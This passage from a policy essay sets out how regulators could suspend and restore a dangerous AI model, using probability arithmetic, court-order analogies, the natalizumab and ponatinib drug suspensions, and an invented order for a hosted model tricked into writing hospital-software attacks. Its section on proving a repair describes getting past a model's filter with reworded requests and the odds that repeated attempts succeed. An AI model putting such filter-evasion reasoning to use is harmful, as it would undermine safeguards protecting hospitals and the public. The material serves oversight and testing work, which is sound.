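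Suppose the estimated probability that the model is dangerous starts at 34 percent, and the threshold for suspension is 5 percent. Each week, testers run a new test that would expose a dangerous model 70 percent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10 percent of the time. Each week without a bad result divides the odds of danger by three. The probability falls to about 15 percent after the first week, just over 5 percent after the second and 2 percent after the third, when the suspension should end. But if nobody tests the model, the probability stays at 34 percent and the calculation supports suspension indefinitely.

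An expiry date prevents officials from prolonging a suspension by doing nothing. In US federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. For an AI model, a first order of about a week seems reasonable. It should be renewed only if officials present new evidence that strengthens the case, such as a second laboratory's result or proof that attackers have begun using the technique.

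If a suspension order expires on a fixed date, a provider could stall until then, so the time limit should pause while the provider withholds records that officials have requested. The fixed date might also put a dangerous model back in use because a test took longer than planned. Officials should be able to keep a narrow restriction for a few more days if they can show that the test is under way and explain the delay.

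#### What proves a repair

The first test is to repeat the original attack, but a provider can pass that by blocking a few exact phrases. Testers who know how the repair works should therefore try to get around it with reworded requests and harder tasks. If a filter blocks 99 percent of attempts, roughly the figure for Fable 5's repair, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is much lower if the provider closes an account after the third blocked attempt, so testers should examine the filter and the account monitoring together.

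Someone other than the provider should run at least some of these tests on the version customers will use, and should count how many harmless requests it refuses.

Lifting a suspension shouldn't prevent officials from acting again. The Commission's AI rules let it reopen closed proceedings if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risk has changed significantly. A similar rule for suspensions would make officials less afraid to restore a model early, though they should need new facts to suspend it again.

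### Two drugs that came back

A suspended product can also return without being repaired. Two drugs returned after regulators learned who should take them and how to limit the danger.

#### Natalizumab, 2005–2006

In November 2004, the FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri) for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. By then about 1,100 patients with the disease had taken it for a year or more, and the FDA (2005) reported that no one in the pre-approval trials had developed PML, a rare viral brain infection that often kills or disables.

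On February 28, 2005, Biogen Idec and Elan, the companies behind natalizumab, suspended sales after two trial patients developed PML and one of them died. A third case, also fatal, was soon found in a patient who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The first two patients had also been taking interferon beta-1a, so it was unclear whether natalizumab had caused the disease. Russell Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, later explained that only further data verified the link. But PML is so rare in people with healthy immune systems that two cases in the trials were hard to dismiss as chance.

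During the suspension, the companies evaluated more than 3,000 patients for cases that doctors had missed and confirmed none (Elan, 2006). The three cases already known, among 3,000 people, suggest a risk of about 1 in 1,000, although with so few cases the true figure could have been between 0.2 and 2.8 in 1,000. The search was valuable mainly because it made a much larger hidden problem unlikely.

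According to the FDA (2006), patients who had taken natalizumab in earlier trials were the first to get it back. In March 2006 an advisory committee voted unanimously for its return to the market, and the FDA agreed on June 5. The drug was the same, but the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab* explains that it was now for patients whom other treatments had failed or who couldn't tolerate them. They were to take it alone because too little was known about combining it with other drugs. Doctors, infusion centres and their pharmacies had to register, and MDedge reported that doctors were to stop treatment at the first sign of PML. The agency acknowledged that there would be more deaths, according to FDAnews (2006).

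The restriction on combining natalizumab with other drugs was partly a guess. In 2008 doctors found PML in patients taking natalizumab alone, so avoiding combinations had not removed the danger. Continued monitoring showed that the risk grew with longer treatment, and from 2012 American doctors could use an approved blood test to identify patients at lower risk. Officials who restore an AI model with restrictions should likewise expect some of the restrictions to be wrong and keep collecting evidence that would show which ones.

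#### Ponatinib, 2013

Ponatinib, sold as Iclusig, treats some leukaemias, including those with a mutation that made every similar drug then available ineffective. When the FDA approved it in December 2012, 8 percent of trial patients had suffered serious clots in their arteries and 3 percent had clots in their veins. By October 2013, after longer observation, serious blood vessel problems, including heart attacks and strokes, had affected about 24 percent of patients in one trial, where the median treatment time was 1.3 years, and 48 percent in another, where it was 2.7 years.

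On October 31 the manufacturer, Ariad, agreed to the FDA's request to suspend sales. Some patients had no other effective drug, so the FDA let doctors apply for ponatinib for individual patients. On December 20, seven weeks later, it allowed sales to resume for people with the mutation and others for whom no similar drug was suitable. It also required stronger warnings and further research on the dose.

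The suspension was much shorter than natalizumab's 15 months, probably because the FDA already had the trial figures and mainly had to decide who should still take the drug. European regulators kept the drug on sale with stricter advice, which suggests that the FDA might have managed with a restriction from the start. In 2020, the FDA approved a schedule for some patients that starts with a high dose and reduces it once the drug has worked, which was closer to a repair.

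The nearest AI equivalent to these returns is restoring a dangerous ability only for users who need it and can handle it safely, as the Commerce Department did when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Officials who can identify such users at the start should exempt them from the initial suspension order.

### A model order

The FDA's rules for device orders are a good starting point. An order must identify the product, state what the company has to do and why, and name an agency employee who will receive requests for a hearing. The invented order below adds an expiry date and conditions for lifting the suspension. It concerns Model A, a hosted model that someone has tricked into writing attacks on hospital software.

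| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | There is about a 20 percent chance that attackers will use Model A, version 3.1, to break into hospitals within the next seven days. |
| Evidence relied on | A researcher obtained working attacks on three hospital programs in 14 of 20 attempts. A government laboratory repeated the result on the public version. Two rival models and an ordinary security scanner failed the same tasks. The provider has received the prompts in a confidential annex. |
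| Evidence against | The provider searched 30 days of logs and found no customer using the technique. The search did not cover access through other companies' products. |
| Scope | The provider must block Model A from analysing or writing code. Its other functions stay available. The 40 hospital security teams listed in the annex keep full access. |
| Why a milder measure is not enough | The provider's new filter missed half of the reworded requests in a test yesterday. |
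| Treatment of rivals | The laboratory will test four more models by March 4, and the same standard will apply to them. |
| Records | The provider must keep the model's weights and all relevant logs. |
| Date of review | Hearing on March 3, 2027, before an official who took no part in this order. Written decision by March 5. |
| Expiry | 9 a.m. on March 8, 2027. Any renewal requires stronger evidence and lasts no more than seven days. |
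| Conditions for lifting | The order ends early if the laboratory makes 300 varied attempts on the repaired model without obtaining a working attack, or if it finds that a tool already on sale can do the same tasks equally well. The provider must also report how many harmless coding requests the model refuses before and after the repair. |
| Publication | The agency publishes this order today without the annex, and will reconsider the annex 30 days after the repair. |
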